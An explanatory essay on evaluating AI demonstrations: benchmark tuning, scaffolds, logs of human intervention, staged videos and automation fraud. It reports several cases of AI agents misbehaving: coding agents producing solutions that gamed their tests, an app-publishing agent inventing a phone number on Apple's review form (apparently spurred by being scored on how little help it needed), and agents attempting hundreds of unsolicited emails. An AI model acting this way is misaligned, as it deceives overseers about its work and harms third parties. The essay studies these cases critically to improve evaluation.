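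Kasparov eventually withdrew the main charge. In a podcast in December 2016, he told Sam Harris that he had changed his mind after going back over the games with modern programs. He now respected the Deep Blue team more and thought less of both players' chess. His demands in 1997 were more reasonable than his accusation. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he asked for a longer match, an independent organiser, and the logs of ten games the machine had played against someone else. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, but they agreed that it was awkward for IBM to be paying all of them. IBM declined and retired Deep Blue. Almost the whole public record of that version under tournament conditions is therefore six games against one opponent, after a year of preparation for him.

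### Did AlphaZero learn without human help?

Twenty years later, in October 2017, DeepMind made the opposite claim in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by David Silver and colleagues, which introduced AlphaGo Zero. Unlike the first AlphaGo, this program began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go by nearly the same method.

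In early 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepMind had overstated how little the programs started with. His main target was the search method. The neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then follows up the suggestions, spends most of its effort on the promising ones, and usually settles on a better move than the network's first choice. Training pushes the network to imitate the search's choices, and the improved network makes the next search better. People wrote the search procedure, and it stayed fixed while the network learned. The programmers also supplied the rules, which the search needs to try out moves.

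DeepMind measured how much search contributes to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The finished program was rated 5,185, and its network without search was rated 3,055. On this scale, a gap of only 400 points means that the stronger side scores about ten points for every one it gives up.

Silver and colleagues disclosed all of this. Their paper lists the knowledge they built in: the rules, the scoring method, a network shaped to fit a grid, and the fact that turning or mirroring a Go board makes no difference to the position. AlphaZero did without the last item, although its engineers still had to design a way of representing positions and moves for each game. The defence is that these items describe the game without advising how to play it well, and a human beginner also gets the rules. All of this built-in knowledge is very different from Deep Blue's 8,000 hand-chosen patterns and its grandmasters'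 openings.

The dispute is mostly about the word "knowledge", and MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, helps to show what each side gets right. MuZero searches using a model of the game that it learned itself, and it matched AlphaZero at all three games. The search therefore did not need a copy of the rules, which answers part of Marcus's objection. But MuZero still used a human-designed tree search and practised in a perfect simulation of each game. It is accurate to say that this family of programs learned to play without human games or strategic advice, but false to say that they learned from nothing. Applying the method to a hospital or a factory would raise the question of who will provide the simulator.

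### Versions tuned for a public ranking

Tuning for a leaderboard is a modern practice that closely resembles tuning for an opponent. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, compare two unnamed models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Developers advertise their rankings, so they have a reason to build models that voters like.

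In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and announced a rating of 1417, second on LMArena's leaderboard. The rating was for a different model, which Meta described in the announcement as an experimental chat version and, in small print beside a chart, as optimised for conversation. Readers of the published comparisons noticed its long, chatty answers and many emoji. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its policy. When LMArena added the downloadable Maverick, that version ranked 32nd, behind several models that were months older.

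The 1417 was a real score for a model that existed, and a close reader could find the disclosure. But the score was almost useless to a developer choosing a model. The fall from second to 32nd doesn't measure how good Maverick was at programming or arithmetic either, since the votes partly reward style. Readers should discount the ranking heavily and look elsewhere for evidence of those skills.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions privately on the site and publish only the results they wanted. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Some of the advantage comes from selecting the luckiest score. The rest comes from tuning, because developers learn what voters prefer from each private test. The site's data also help developers tune their models.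 The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with open weights had together received less than a third.

LMArena replied that it had publicly announced private testing, that any developer could take part, and that a company which submits more versions is not being unfair to one which submits fewer. That is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism if small developers really had the same access, which Singh and colleagues dispute. It does not help a reader who uses the ranking to compare products, because LMArena did not list the number of private trials behind an entry next to its score.

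### One game, two scaffolds

People can also tune a model's scaffold without changing the model. In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a 1996 game in which the player explores towns and caves and collects eight badges. Soon afterwards Joel Zhang, an engineer with no connection to Google, started a similar stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the sister game, Pokémon Blue. In April a widely shared post pointed out that Gemini had got further than Claude, and many people took this as a comparison of the two models.

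Both models received screenshots together with information from the game's memory, and both could press the buttons. The rest of the help differed.

| Help with | Claude's scaffold | Gemini's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering places | Notes that the model wrote for itself | A text map that filled in as the model explored |
| Getting around | A tool for walking to a spot on the current screen | A helper that planned routes over the explored map |
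| Puzzles | No special tool | A helper for the caves where the player pushes boulders |

The models struggled most with navigation, and Claude spent days lost in one early cave. A map that marks which squares the player can walk on removes much of that difficulty. Zhang himself warned viewers against treating the streams as a comparison, since the two models had different tools and information.

Gemini finished the game in May 2025 after 813 hours, and Zhang kept changing the scaffold throughout that run. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 labels it a development run and adds a second one, in which the scaffold stayed fixed and the model finished in about 406 hours. The second result deserves more weight because nobody was fixing problems as they arose, but it still depends on tools that Zhang had designed after watching the model fail at this game. The two runs support the claim that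 Gemini 2.5 Pro could complete Pokémon Blue with a scaffold made for it. Finding out which model played better would have required running both in the same scaffold.

A limited scaffold can also make a model look less capable than it is. Claude's slow progress is weak evidence that it could not have finished the game, because nobody had given it a map. Custom scaffolds can be legitimate, too. A company that wants software to process its invoices will build tools for invoices, so the tuned result is the relevant one for that company if it can put as much work into its tools.

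### Questions to ask about tuning

A reader should first establish which exact version produced the result and whether outsiders can obtain it. Model names are a poor guide, as the Maverick case showed, so a reader should look for a full version label and for words such as "experimental", "custom" or "optimised" in footnotes and chart captions. A version that nobody else can use is a warning sign but not proof of heavy tuning, since developers also hold systems back because of cost or safety. Without access, though, outsiders can't check the next question for themselves.

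One test is to change the task slightly and see how the system performs. Campbell told Spicer that if someone altered the way a pawn moves, a grandmaster would adapt, while Deep Blue would stop working until people reprogrammed it and perhaps rebuilt its chips. OpenAI Five showed a milder version of this problem when it played worse with eight extra heroes. A sharp drop in performance after a small change suggests that people fitted the system to the task as shown. For a general model, a tester can reword the problem, swap the map, or take away one tool at a time. If the score collapses without the map, much of the system's performance depended on it.

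The next thing to establish is when someone last changed the system, and whether they did so after seeing it fail at the same task. Repairing a fault, as Hoane did after game one, is ordinary engineering. But each such change turns the earlier attempts into practice, so only attempts after the last change show what the finished system does. The developers should be able to supply a log of changes. A refusal is informative, but it isn't proof of wrongdoing, since IBM's refusal concealed only a bishop move that the machine had found itself.

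Who did the tuning, and for how long, also matters. Benjamin's work lasted about nine months, and a buyer without a resident grandmaster should not expect the same results from the same machine. Developers often count computer time but leave out expert time, which is harder to measure.

Finally, the same questions apply to the opponent or rival system. In the chess results DeepMind first announced in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. Critics pointed out that Stockfish had played without an opening book, with little memory, and with a fixed minute for each move, although its programmers had put a good deal of work into how it decides when to spend more time on a move. DeepMind played another 1,000 games on terms much closer to Stockfish's normal settings and published them a year later. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

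## Recording help given during a run

People often keep helping the system after a run has started. They restart a crashed program, type in a password, or point out a mistake. Whoever runs a demonstration should log each intervention as it happens, and anyone judging the demonstration should ask for the log, because "engineers stepped in three times" could mean three restarts or three hints that solved the problem.

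Each entry should give the time, what the person did, the reason and the effect. It should quote any message to the system word for word, since a hint can contain the answer. In the GPT-4 test with the TaskRabbit worker, a researcher typed the model's output and, at one point, replaced the model's reasoning. An entry that said only "a researcher assisted with the browser" would not distinguish between these two very different kinds of help.

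People help during a run for three kinds of reasons. An *outside rule* may call for a person, as when a website requires a human to approve a login. The *infrastructure* may fail, as when a server goes down. Or the person may be making up for a *limitation of the system*, such as its tendency to forget instructions or give up too early. Only the last kind counts directly against the system's ability, though the others still matter to anyone who plans to run it unattended.

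The effect of the help is the hardest part of the record to fill in, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. The simplest remedy is to run the task both with and without help. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the test. With human guidance, one of them succeeded, and its network could carry out multi-step computations it had not seen in training.

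*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) offers a more efficient method, in which testers intervene at random points within a single run and estimate the effects from what follows. The estimates must account for how each intervention changes the situations in which later ones occur. The method doesn't work on an ordinary demonstration afterwards, because people usually step in when things are going badly, not at random.

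### Why some tests permit help

Kapoor and colleagues call the long, real-world trials they recommend *open-world evaluations*, and give five loose criteria for them:

- The agent works in a live setting, with real users or services.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are few enough tasks to inspect each one closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that is incidental to the ability under test.
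- The verdict rests mainly on the logs, not on an average score.

No single criterion is decisive. Claude's Pokémon stream qualifies even though the game was sealed off from the outside world.

Some evaluators permit help because they want to find the upper bound of what agents can do. Suppose an agent could do every part of a two-week job except solve a CAPTCHA at the start. A benchmark would record a failure, and a government hoping for early warning of new capabilities would not learn that the agent could do the rest. A person can solve the CAPTCHA in seconds. That is easy to arrange for a single task, but impractical for hundreds of benchmark tasks every time a new model comes out.

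Help during a run makes the agent's work harder to separate from the helper's. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that without careful records, the headline can overstate the agent's autonomy. They surveyed ten such efforts from February 2025 to March 2026 and labeled the human role in each.

| Effort | What the agents had to do | Human role, as labelled in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Play through a video game | Setup only |
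| AI Village | Pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity | Setup only |
| Project Vend | Run a small shop in Anthropic's office | Monitoring |
| Cursor's browser | Write a web browser | Setup only |
| Anthropic's C compiler | Write a compiler | Monitoring |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Write an article, move another to a new site, rebuild a web tool | Setup only |
| OpenAI's design tool | Write a design program in about 25 hours | Setup only |
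| Cloudflare's vinext | Rebuild a popular web framework | Collaborative |
| Training a computer | Train a network to act as a computer | Mixed: one version alone, one with guidance |
| Nanochat autoresearch | Speed up the training of a small language model | Collaborative |

The labels are coarse. Kapoor and colleagues mark the Pokémon stream as setup only, but elsewhere in the paper they cite it as an example of a task with human intervention. The labels also don't show how much the setup contributed, which was a great deal in the two biggest software projects on the list.

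### The C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Working without internet access, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three families of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

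Carlini left the coding to the agents and put most of his own effort into their surroundings. He found good test suites, kept the test output short so that it would not swamp the model's limited working memory, and wrote new tests when he saw the agents making a new kind of mistake. At least two of his changes belong in a log of interventions:

- Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones. Carlini built a pipeline that checked each change automatically and enforced the checks more strictly.
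- When the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, the long-established free compiler, and only the remaining files with Claude's. Each agent could then chase a different bug, and eventually Claude's compiler handled all the files.

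Carlini says that the agents worked "without active human intervention", which is accurate if intervening means talking to an agent while it works. But rebuilding the tests because the agents are stuck also changes what they do next. Carlini made the GCC change because sixteen agents could not work out how to divide one large job, and it got them moving again. A fair claim, which would still have sounded far-fetched a year earlier, is that agents can write a working C compiler when they have excellent tests, an existing compiler to check against, and an expert watching for trouble.

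Carlini disclosed several faults in the compiler. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none.

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the example in the project's own instructions, a program that prints "hello world", did not compile on a newly installed system because the compiler looked in the wrong folders for some standard files. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison, found that Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of the kernel without an error, but that the build then failed at the linking stage with about 40,000 errors. Carlini's kernel may have worked because he used GCC's assembler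 and linker. In the same comparison, SQLite, a widely used database, gave correct answers when built with Claude's compiler, but took over two hours to finish a set of operations that GCC's unoptimised build finished in about ten seconds.

Those faults count heavily against any claim that the compiler could replace GCC, which Carlini never made, but much less against the claim that agents can keep a large project moving for two weeks. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared a review by Chris Lattner, a well-known compiler designer, who was generally impressed.

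### The browser

In January 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor announced that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, writing over a million lines of code. Lin, the engineer in charge, presented the project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* as a test of how many agents could work together. The company's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) covered the project for Fortune in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, under a headline that included the words "with no human help".

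The headline seems to be right for the week itself. In the interview Willison published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin said that people could stop a run but not steer it. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the rest of the human contribution. Early on, people started agents by hand and nudged them when they stopped. The team redesigned the scaffold several times after watching it fail, and rewrote the agents' instructions as the project went on. It also added time limits and resource controls when the agents neglected speed or wrote code that leaked memory. Lin wrote that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

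People did all of this tuning before and between runs, so a log covering only the famous week could be empty. A log of help should therefore start with the first attempt and record changes to the instructions as well as messages sent during a run.

Two days after the announcement, a developer writing as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). None of the latest 100 saved versions compiled cleanly, and Cursor had published no build instructions. The developer conceded that Cursor never explicitly said the browser worked, but objected that the announcement gave that impression.

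Within days Cursor had added instructions. Willison followed them and got a working browser, as he wrote in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). The browser displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly, with obvious flaws such as a huge plus sign near the search button. Lin later explained that he had let agents leave small errors in the shared code for others to fix, because insisting on perfect code at every step slowed everyone down. That helps to explain why so many saved versions were broken, but not whether agents or people repaired the version that Willison ran, which one line in a log would have recorded.

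The claim that the agents built the browser "from scratch" also needs qualifying. They used outside software for some jobs, including part of the page layout. Lin attributed this to his instructions, which had not specified what the agents had to write themselves, and a later run listed the libraries they must not use. One agent had also switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the browser's own version was unfinished. Outsiders could not have learned of these choices from the number of lines written or the length of the run.

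### The iPhone app, entry by entry

The iPhone app test is the best one to work through because Kapoor and colleagues recorded the interventions and published the logs. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Its breathing-exercise app was deliberately easy because the researchers wanted to know whether an agent could handle Apple's App Store paperwork, including security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review.

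The preparation took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The team set up a virtual Mac, a logging system, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and an email provider. Two dry runs then exposed bugs in the scaffold, which the team fixed. The dry runs stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

In the main run, the agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes for $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent spent about $975 checking for news every five minutes. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes. At that interval, waiting would have cost roughly $160 if each check had cost the same. Partway through, the agent itself began handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. The total of about $1,000 is therefore far higher than it needed to be, mostly because people chose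 the five-minute interval.

The five interventions, sorted by class, were as follows.

| What the team did | Reason | Class | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled a two-factor security prompt and a login to the Apple developer account (two interventions) | Apple blocks software from clicking on sensitive prompts | Outside rule | The agent had the access it needed |
| Restarted OpenClaw | Its background program had crashed | Infrastructure | The agent resumed |
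| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy calls for a human decision | Outside rule | The app went live |
| Suggested reusing the login details it already had | The agent could not find them | Limitation of the system | The agent found a stored access key and went back to checking on the review |

In the last case, the wording of the hint matters because it prompted the agent to act without containing the solution. A team member suggested using the old login details and getting past the security prompt. The agent instead found a different key, in the place where such keys are normally stored, and never needed to log in. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the lapse was a failure of memory and not a gap in capability. That is generous, because keeping track of what one already has is a large part of any job that lasts ten days.

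### Counting the same run differently

If the crash counts against the agent, the number of avoidable interventions rises from one to two. It should count only if the claim covers the scaffold as well as the model. OpenClaw's crash is weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, which would work just as well in a more reliable scaffold. But a small business that installs the two together will also have the crashes, and will need someone available to restart the program.

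The cause of a crash matters as well. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ran a command that shut down its own loop. On a list of interventions, this would look like an infrastructure failure, although the agent caused it.

Counting the setup as help makes a larger difference. It took eight hours of human work, more than ten times as long as the agent spent building and submitting the app, so anyone with a single app to publish would have saved little or no labour. Kapoor and colleagues were mainly worried about spammers, who would do the setup once. For a spammer publishing a thousand apps, the setup would take less than half a minute per app.

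By the same arithmetic, the excused interventions matter more. A person has to approve the release of every app. If that and the security prompts took five minutes per app, a thousand apps would need 83 hours of human attention, about ten times as long as the setup. Apple's rules don't count against the agent's ability, but they may be one of the better obstacles to the flood of apps that Kapoor and colleagues warn about. A reader told only of "one avoidable intervention" would not learn this.

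### The invented phone number

The agent had asked the team for help when it couldn't find its login details. But when Apple asked for a phone number on its review form, the agent made one up, using the range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team noticed the made-up number only after the run, when it went through the logs.

A list of interventions has no entry for this, because nobody intervened. Someone watching closely would have stopped the agent and supplied a real number, raising the count to six. A low count can therefore mean that a system needed little help, or that nobody noticed when it needed help. A system judged on the count also does better if it hides its problems. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on how often it needed avoidable human help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. They told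 it this so that it would know it could hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs, since an agent too reluctant to ask would have looked weaker than it was.

The best argument for publishing complete logs alongside the list of interventions, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, is that outsiders can then look for errors that nobody corrected and disagree with how the testers classified the rest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a later test of agents on research papers, followed the same practice and also released the agents' files and the expert reviews. Logs don't make a run repeatable, and those from a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Kapoor and colleagues expect that they have missed things in their own logs.

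Reading logs after a run is also too late to prevent harm. In the AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second agent that reads the log as the first one works and flags anything odd. It might catch an invented phone number, for example. Whenever an alarm led a person to step in, that would be added to the list of interventions.

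### Which obstacles are incidental?

Kapoor and colleagues permit help only with obstacles incidental to the capability being tested, and they concede that it can be hard to separate the agent's achievement from the helper's. Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on the task. A CAPTCHA is incidental to writing an iPhone app, but getting past one was the whole task in the TaskRabbit test. They also list refusals among the obstacles that testers may clear away, which suits a safety team asking what the model could do if misused. But a hospital whose staff will run into the same refusals every day should count them as part of the product.

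Help with clicking through a website is a harder case. Epoch AI's Anson Ho asked agents to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, and they had trouble with basic on-screen operations. The article already existed, so the clicking was most of the job. If a helper had done it on the grounds that the real work was editorial, the agents would have received credit for the helper's work.

Such cases depend partly on whether the obstacle will still be there when people use the system for the purpose in the claim, and partly on how much skill the help required. Anyone can restart a program or approve a login, and a developer could probably automate some of those steps. Carlini's GCC test required an expert who understood why the agents were stuck, so his help supplied part of the ability demonstrated.

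Before the run starts, testers should write down what help they will allow, because afterwards it is tempting to blame every embarrassing failure on bad luck with the equipment. If a case is still doubtful, they can report the count with and without it.

Even a perfect log covers only the obstacles that came up. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the breathing app, although its sound switch did nothing and its store picture had visible formatting errors. The agent never had to answer a rejection, so the run gives no evidence that it could have handled one without help.

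## Staged videos and remote operators

An intervention log is designed for demonstrations in which the machine does the job and a person occasionally helps. In some well-known demonstrations, a person did the job, or events did not happen as the recording showed them. Such a demonstration can provide almost no evidence for what the audience concluded, though it often still supports a narrower claim.

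### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves, and published a video of one doing so on public roads in California. In the opening caption, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself."

A lawsuit revealed how Tesla made the video. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla, using the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, hit a highway barrier, and his family sued. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified under oath in 2022, and Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023. He said the team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand. Drivers had to take control during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show that it could park itself.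 Elluswamy said that the video did not show what cars on sale at the time could do, and that the team had wanted to portray what it was possible to build.

In the testimony Reuters reported, Elluswamy did not say that anyone steered during the published footage, so the caption may be literally true of that drive. But the team had mapped the road and rehearsed on it, so the drive was poor evidence about any other road and no evidence about customers' cars. Also in January 2023, Bloomberg published emails in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told staff that they could hard-code parts of the demonstration because proper code would replace them later. Musk added that he would present it as something the car *would* be able to do, but the caption was in the present tense.

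### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini model in December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, moves objects around a table and talks to the model, which seems to watch through a camera and reply at once. After the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked how Google had made the video, the company said it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the note under the video, Google had disclosed only that it shortened the delays and the answers.

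The prompts also contained more help than viewers heard. In the video, the model sees three hand gestures and works out that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. A Google blog post for developers shows that the model received the three images together, with a hint that it was a game. The person in the video also asks whether some drawings of the Sun and planets are in the right order. The typed prompt included an instruction to consider their distance from the Sun.

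Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what such products could look like. That defends only the claim that Gemini could identify the game from well-chosen pictures and a hint. The live conversation shown in the video did not take place. When Google showed a prototype assistant called Project Astra five months later, it said the new video consisted of two continuous takes. Since 2025 Google's phone assistant has been able to discuss what the camera shows, so the 2023 video was a good forecast, but it was misleading about the model Google was launching.

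### Optimus at the party

In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's gloved hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's. Musk added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously.

That October, at an event near Los Angeles, Optimus robots walked among the guests, poured drinks and made conversation. Bloomberg reported that Tesla employees had overseen many of the interactions remotely, although the robots could walk without outside control. The Verge saw signs of human involvement in the robots' different voices and in their immediate answers with matching gestures. It also reported that one operator, in a mock-robotic voice, told a guest that a human was assisting the machine. The Verge did not think Tesla had tried very hard to pass the robots off as autonomous.

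Guests who asked could therefore learn the truth, but people who watched short clips online mostly could not. The evening was reasonable evidence that the robots could walk in a crowd and had hands good enough for a skilled operator to pour a drink with, but not that the software could do the bartending.

### How robot makers label remote control now

The Norwegian-American company 1X was unusually open about remote operation when it put its home robot, NEO, on sale in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal found that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot for every chore she saw. 1X said owners could book one of its staff to operate the robot remotely for tasks it had not learned. Buyers can judge the product from that description, though privacy then matters as much as autonomy.

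Viewers can also be too suspicious. In November 2025 many insisted that a humanoid robot from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng was a person in a costume, so the company cut open the covering of its leg on stage to show the machinery. This disproved the costume theory but did not rule out a remote operator.

On 25 October 2026 the carmaker Faraday Future took an $89,000 humanoid to Brooklyn Bridge Park in New York, where it strolled, danced, sang to children and posed for photographs. Its staff hope such robots will become nannies, teachers or companions. The company's chief technology officer operated it with a small remote control, according to 星島日報's *AI機械人現身公園學習互動* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report that cites the New York Post. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) mentions the remote control in its summary and says the developers were collecting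 data, but its headline mentions only the learning.

A small remote has too few controls to move every joint, so the robot probably kept its own balance and ran stored routines that the operator selected. The demonstration is some evidence about its walking, but none about whether it could look after a child, because a person was deciding what it did.

On 3 December the same company sent a humanoid called Futurist down Fifth Avenue. AFP's story, published in Japan Today as *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*, describes the robot as AI-powered and notes that it avoided bumping into anyone, but does not mention whether someone was steering. The robot has ChatGPT built in but did not answer AFP's questions, and it responds to voice prompts only "when properly set up". Given what happened in the park, readers should treat the question of control as open, since an "AI-powered"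 robot can use AI to keep its balance while a person makes every decision.

### Presto: a person behind every order

Audiences at these events lost little if they misunderstood what they saw, but investors can lose a lot. In 2025, US authorities acted in two cases where companies had told investors that software was doing work that people were actually doing.

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at fast-food drive-throughs, and claimed in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that it eliminated human order taking. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and software read the confirmation back. The system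 could not process any order without the worker. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

Presto nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in Manila typed in full could count as automated. In January 2023, an executive objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

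Presto's first correction was also misleading, because it understated how much the product relied on human agents. In November 2023, after learning of the investigation, Presto disclosed that over 70% of orders needed human agents. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* contrasted that figure with the company's August claim that 95% of orders needed no human intervention. But in mid-December Presto clarified that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants with the advanced version. At the other restaurants using Presto's own technology, which were the substantial majority, 100% of orders needed human agents.

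The SEC found that Presto had violated Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids raising money through untrue or misleading statements of material fact. The SEC only had to show negligence, not intent to deceive. It also found violations of company reporting rules, partly because Presto had no established process for checking its filings. According to the SEC's summary, Presto accepted a cease-and-desist order without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no civil penalty. A securities lawyer quoted in The D&O Diary, a blog on company directors' liability, was "pretty sure" that this was the first SEC enforcement action over AI claims against a company that files public reports.

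### Nate: the alleged zero

Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, faces criminal charges and a civil complaint over his claims about its automation. Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. The SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger told one investor the automation rate was above 90%. Federal prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that the true rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines allegedly made the purchases by hand, and Fortune's *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* (2025) reports that people in Romania allegedly handled orders too.

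Investors could try the app, but according to the law firm Holland & Knight's (2025) summary of the SEC's case, Saniger told engineers to stand by during product demonstrations and complete the test purchases. Prosecutors also allege that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and called the rate a trade secret. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. From late 2021 the company added simple bots, the kind of software Saniger had assured investors it did not use.

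Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. Fraud charges require proof of intent, which the Presto settlement did not. The SEC's notice, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), puts the money raised at over $42 million. In both cases the legal problem was what the company told investors. It is lawful to employ people to place orders, and a company that described the arrangement accurately would have faced little legal risk from either authority.

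### Are remote control and concept videos legitimate?

Robot makers rightly argue that remote control is an ordinary way to collect training data. In early 2024 Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn of Stanford University published Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels. An operator guided it through each task about 50 times, and a model trained on the recordings could then do tasks such as frying and serving a shrimp without an operator. The researchers also posted clips of the robot doing other household jobs under human control, and labelled them as such.

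Presto's supporters could similarly argue that keeping people in the loop is a common way to train AI and ensure accuracy, as Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* explains. Presto's later chief executive, Lefevre, thought the agents stepped in too often, which made the AI look less efficient than it was and kept it from learning from unusual orders. If so, the 70% figure overstates how often the advanced version needed help. This argument doesn't apply to the original version, which couldn't take an order alone.

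If a person was controlling the machine to train it, the session still doesn't show what the machine can do after training. Demonstrating that takes a run with the operator disconnected, and a company that has such a run will normally want to show it.

The defence that these were concept videos is weaker. Car makers and computer companies have long filmed products that do not exist, and viewers do not feel cheated because they know what they are watching. Google's video did not make clear that it was a concept video. It appeared at the launch of a real model, and its note about delays suggested that everything else had happened as shown. Tesla's caption made a factual claim about one car on one drive. A concept video needs a label on the picture itself, because people often share clips without their descriptions.

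### Signs of staging

None of the signs below proves that anyone staged a demonstration, since each has an innocent explanation. Asking the company will often settle the matter.

| Sign | What it can hide | Innocent explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | Failures, or a person resetting the scene | The task is long and dull | Is there a continuous recording? |
| Altered speed | Long pauses, or slow movement | The same | How long did the task really take? |
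| No statement that the run was unassisted | A remote operator | Nobody thought to add one | Did anyone send the machine a command during the run? |
| Fluent conversation from a robot | A person speaking through it | A built-in language model | Who or what produces the speech, and does the same system move the arms? |
| No outsider chooses the task | A rehearsed routine | Safety around a heavy machine | Can a visitor ask for something unplanned? |

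At Tesla's party in 2024, fluent conversation was a strong clue that a person was operating a robot remotely. It is now a weak clue, since any robot can run a good language model. Gestures that fit the conversation perfectly are still a reason to ask whether someone is controlling the robot. Good labels for robot videos are short. For example, in March 2024 Corey Lynch of the robot maker Figure wrote that the robot's behaviours in a video were learned, not teleoperated, and that the footage ran at normal speed.

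The word "autonomous" needs the same scrutiny as Presto's "non-intervention". It may describe only a robot's walking, or mean only that nobody in the room was controlling it. It is useful to ask whether any person anywhere contributed to the action.

Letting an outsider choose the task exposes a rehearsed routine but not a hidden worker, who can handle an unexpected request better than most software. A buyer can better test for hidden workers by submitting several hundred orders at once, at an hour the company doesn't know in advance, and comparing the response times with those in the demonstration. Software also slows down under load, but it doesn't need extra staff to process the orders.

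## Counting attempts, selection and grading

Even when nobody helps a system during a run, its developers can run it many times and publish only the run that worked. Anyone judging the result therefore needs to know the number of attempts (the denominator). This number is easy to leave out because failed attempts usually produce nothing worth showing.

### What repetition does to a success rate

Developers report repeated attempts in two ways that are easy to confuse. With *success in k tries*, often written pass@k, a grader checks all k attempts and counts the task as solved if any is right. With *best-of-n*, the system makes n attempts, and a person or program picks one before the grader sees any. The two methods give the same score only if the picker finds a correct attempt whenever there is one. Picking at random does no better, on average, than making a single attempt.

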